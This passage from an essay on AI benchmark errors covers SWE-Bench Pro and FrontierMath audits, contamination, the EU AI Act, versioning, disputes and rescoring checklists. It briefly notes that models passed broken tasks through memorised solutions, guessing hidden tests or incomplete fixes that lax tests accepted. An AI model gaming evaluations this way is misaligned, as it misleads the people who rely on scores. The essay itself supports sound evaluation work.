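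OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after finding less contamination in it, meaning that models had seen fewer of the problems or solutions in training. That check did not establish whether the tests were sound, and about five months later OpenAI retracted the recommendation. An automated filter had first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken. Five engineers reviewed each task separately, forming their own opinion before seeing the automated analysis, and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken overall.

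The best model had by then passed 587 tasks, or 80.3 per cent. If the engineers are right that only 482 tasks are sound, the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required, remembered the solution, or written an incomplete repair that a lax test accepted. The engineers named lax tests as the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1 per cent. If model reviewers of checklists resemble these agents, they may be better at noticing unfair demands than missing ones, and people would have to find the omissions.

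A footnote in the second audit shows that the same fault can be blamed on either the test or the description. In February OpenAI called a test "wide" if it checked something absent from the description, which implies that the test is wrong. In the later audit OpenAI calls the same mismatch an "underspecified prompt", which implies that the description is wrong. A checklist can have the same ambiguity. If a user doesn't mention the museum, an item about it is an over-specification. But if the person who set the task wanted a museum visit and forgot to say so, the task needs correcting and the item may be fine. The publisher has to find out what the task was for before deciding whether to change the task or the item.

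FrontierMath was the most carefully made of the three, because mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems for this purpose. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. The correction a month later affected 147 of 350 problems, or 42 per cent. The count rose after human review, apparently because further checking found more errors, although one might have expected a review of a model's flags to lower it.

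Epoch AI then published scores for the corrected set. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reports that all the scores were higher and that models ranked much as before. The errors would have made little difference to someone choosing between two models, but someone using the benchmark to judge how close AI was to research mathematics would have underestimated the models, and may have made decisions that the corrected scores can't undo.

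In all three cases, an organisation with a stake in the benchmark found the errors. OpenAI's models had lost points because of the unfair tests, and OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. The findings can still be correct. OpenAI reported tests that were too lax as well as tests that were too strict, and a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, came first on the corrected FrontierMath. But the pattern fits the walking-tour case, where the parties with the means and motive to look for errors are those whose good answers failed.

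### What the law assigns

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make a model misbehave. The article makes the provider responsible and doesn't mention the people who write the questions. Providers can voluntarily use a code of practice, which the Commission received in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under the code, evaluations should be scientifically rigorous and, in many cases, involve independent external evaluators.

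A provider that relied on a checklist with an obvious gap could hardly call its evaluation rigorous, so the provider seems to be responsible for a bad item even when a contractor wrote it. This interpretation applies only to evaluations of systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks.

Two California bills deal with who checks AI systems. In their 2025 versions, SB 813 provided for private bodies to certify the systems, and AB 1405 provided for a state register of AI auditors. A register would show people where to send complaints, but registration alone would not settle whether an auditor is responsible for a question left out of the audit.

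Contracts can be more specific than any of this. A tourist board can require the benchmark company to search for missing items, correct errors within a month and notify everyone who has received a score. These terms would bind the company without a new law, but they wouldn't protect the care home, which isn't a party to the contract.

### Names, versions and disputes

The easiest remedy is to record who did what. A checklist could name its writer, or the model and the person who ran it, as well as the reviewer and the question the reviewer had to answer. Some experts won't want their names on a checklist that a large company's model has failed. Standard 1.9 calls for qualifications and procedures, so a publisher can report those and keep the names on file. Either way, readers should be able to see whether a pharmacist or a computer science student reviewed a medical checklist.

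A version history lets readers tell which list produced which score. Epoch AI keeps the first version of FrontierMath available and reports how many problems were corrected and removed in each tier. It runs only the 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that it has validated on its own systems, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Such a label is useful because old scores keep circulating long after a publisher has lost confidence in them.

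It also helps to decide in advance what happens when a question turns out to be bad. Epoch AI does this for a set of unsolved problems on its *About FrontierMath* page. If somebody proves that a problem can't be solved as intended, perhaps because the object it asks for doesn't exist, Epoch AI will count the problem as solved if the proof came mainly from an AI system and remove it if the proof came mainly from people. The rule is open to dispute, but because Epoch AI set it in advance, nobody can say it was chosen to favour a particular model.

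Publishing the items would let anyone search for gaps, including people who know things no reviewer knew, such as which café has closed. The case against publishing them is strong. SWE-bench Verified was public, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter that the description didn't make explicit, and the model's reasoning mentioned both the parameter and the software version that had introduced it. A developer might also train its model on the exact items in a published checklist.

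Epoch AI has made only twelve FrontierMath problems public, so mathematicians elsewhere couldn't have found most of the errors and now have to take the corrections largely on trust. Publishing a benchmark doesn't guarantee that people will find its errors either, since about 18 months passed between the release of SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's audit.

Publishers can compromise in several ways. OpenAI suggests protecting files with passwords and marking them with canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters that let developers filter a file out of their training data. A publisher can also release the items after retiring a checklist, or keep them private but publish the list of requirements they are meant to cover and any known gaps. The list reveals some of the test, but a developer who trains a planner to include rest breaks because the list mentions them has improved the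 planner. If a checklist informs decisions about safety, an independent expert should be able to read everything under a nondisclosure agreement.

A dispute process lets people outside the project report errors. *Rights and Responsibilities of Test Takers*, a statement of guidelines hosted by the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, includes a right to raise concerns about a test and to learn how they will be handled. Under rules from the State of Ohio (2018), a school district can have a state test scored again, and pays up to 25 dollars if the score doesn't change. A school can also appeal over a missing score or one it believes was incorrectly assigned. Appeals are a good way to catch a judge's mistake, but they are less suited to finding a missing question because pupils are unlikely to ask for a harder exam.

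An AI model's developer will mostly complain about checklist items that the model fails. Suppose a checklist has 100 equally weighted items, ten of them unnecessary. Two models each fail a different five of the unnecessary items and no others, so both score 95 per cent. If only the first model's developer complains and the publisher deletes the five items that model failed, its score rises to 100 per cent and the second model's falls to 94.7 per cent (90 of 95). The complaints were justified, but the first model now wrongly ranks above the second. A publisher that receives a valid complaint should therefore search the rest of the list for the same fault. It should also invite complaints from users as well as developers, because users can report omissions that no developer would, as when a care home reports that a tour was exhausting.

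After a correction, every score needs to be recalculated. For a needless item, this is simple arithmetic. Deleting the museum item from the record of verdicts changes the score of Plan B, the good walking tour, from 10 out of 12 to 10 out of 10. A missing item is harder to fix because nobody judged the answers on it. The publisher needs to have kept the answers, and a judge has to reread all of them to check for rest breaks. If the publisher kept only the scores, or the developer has since withdrawn the model, the old result can't be repaired and should carry a warning.

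The *QC Guidelines* of Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation (NITE) hold everyone involved in scoring and reporting responsible for anticipating and dealing with errors such as a wrong answer key. An AI developer that has trained a planner on the checklist has to do more than rescore it. The planner has already learned to leave out rest breaks, so the developer has to train it again or stop offering it to people who need to sit down.
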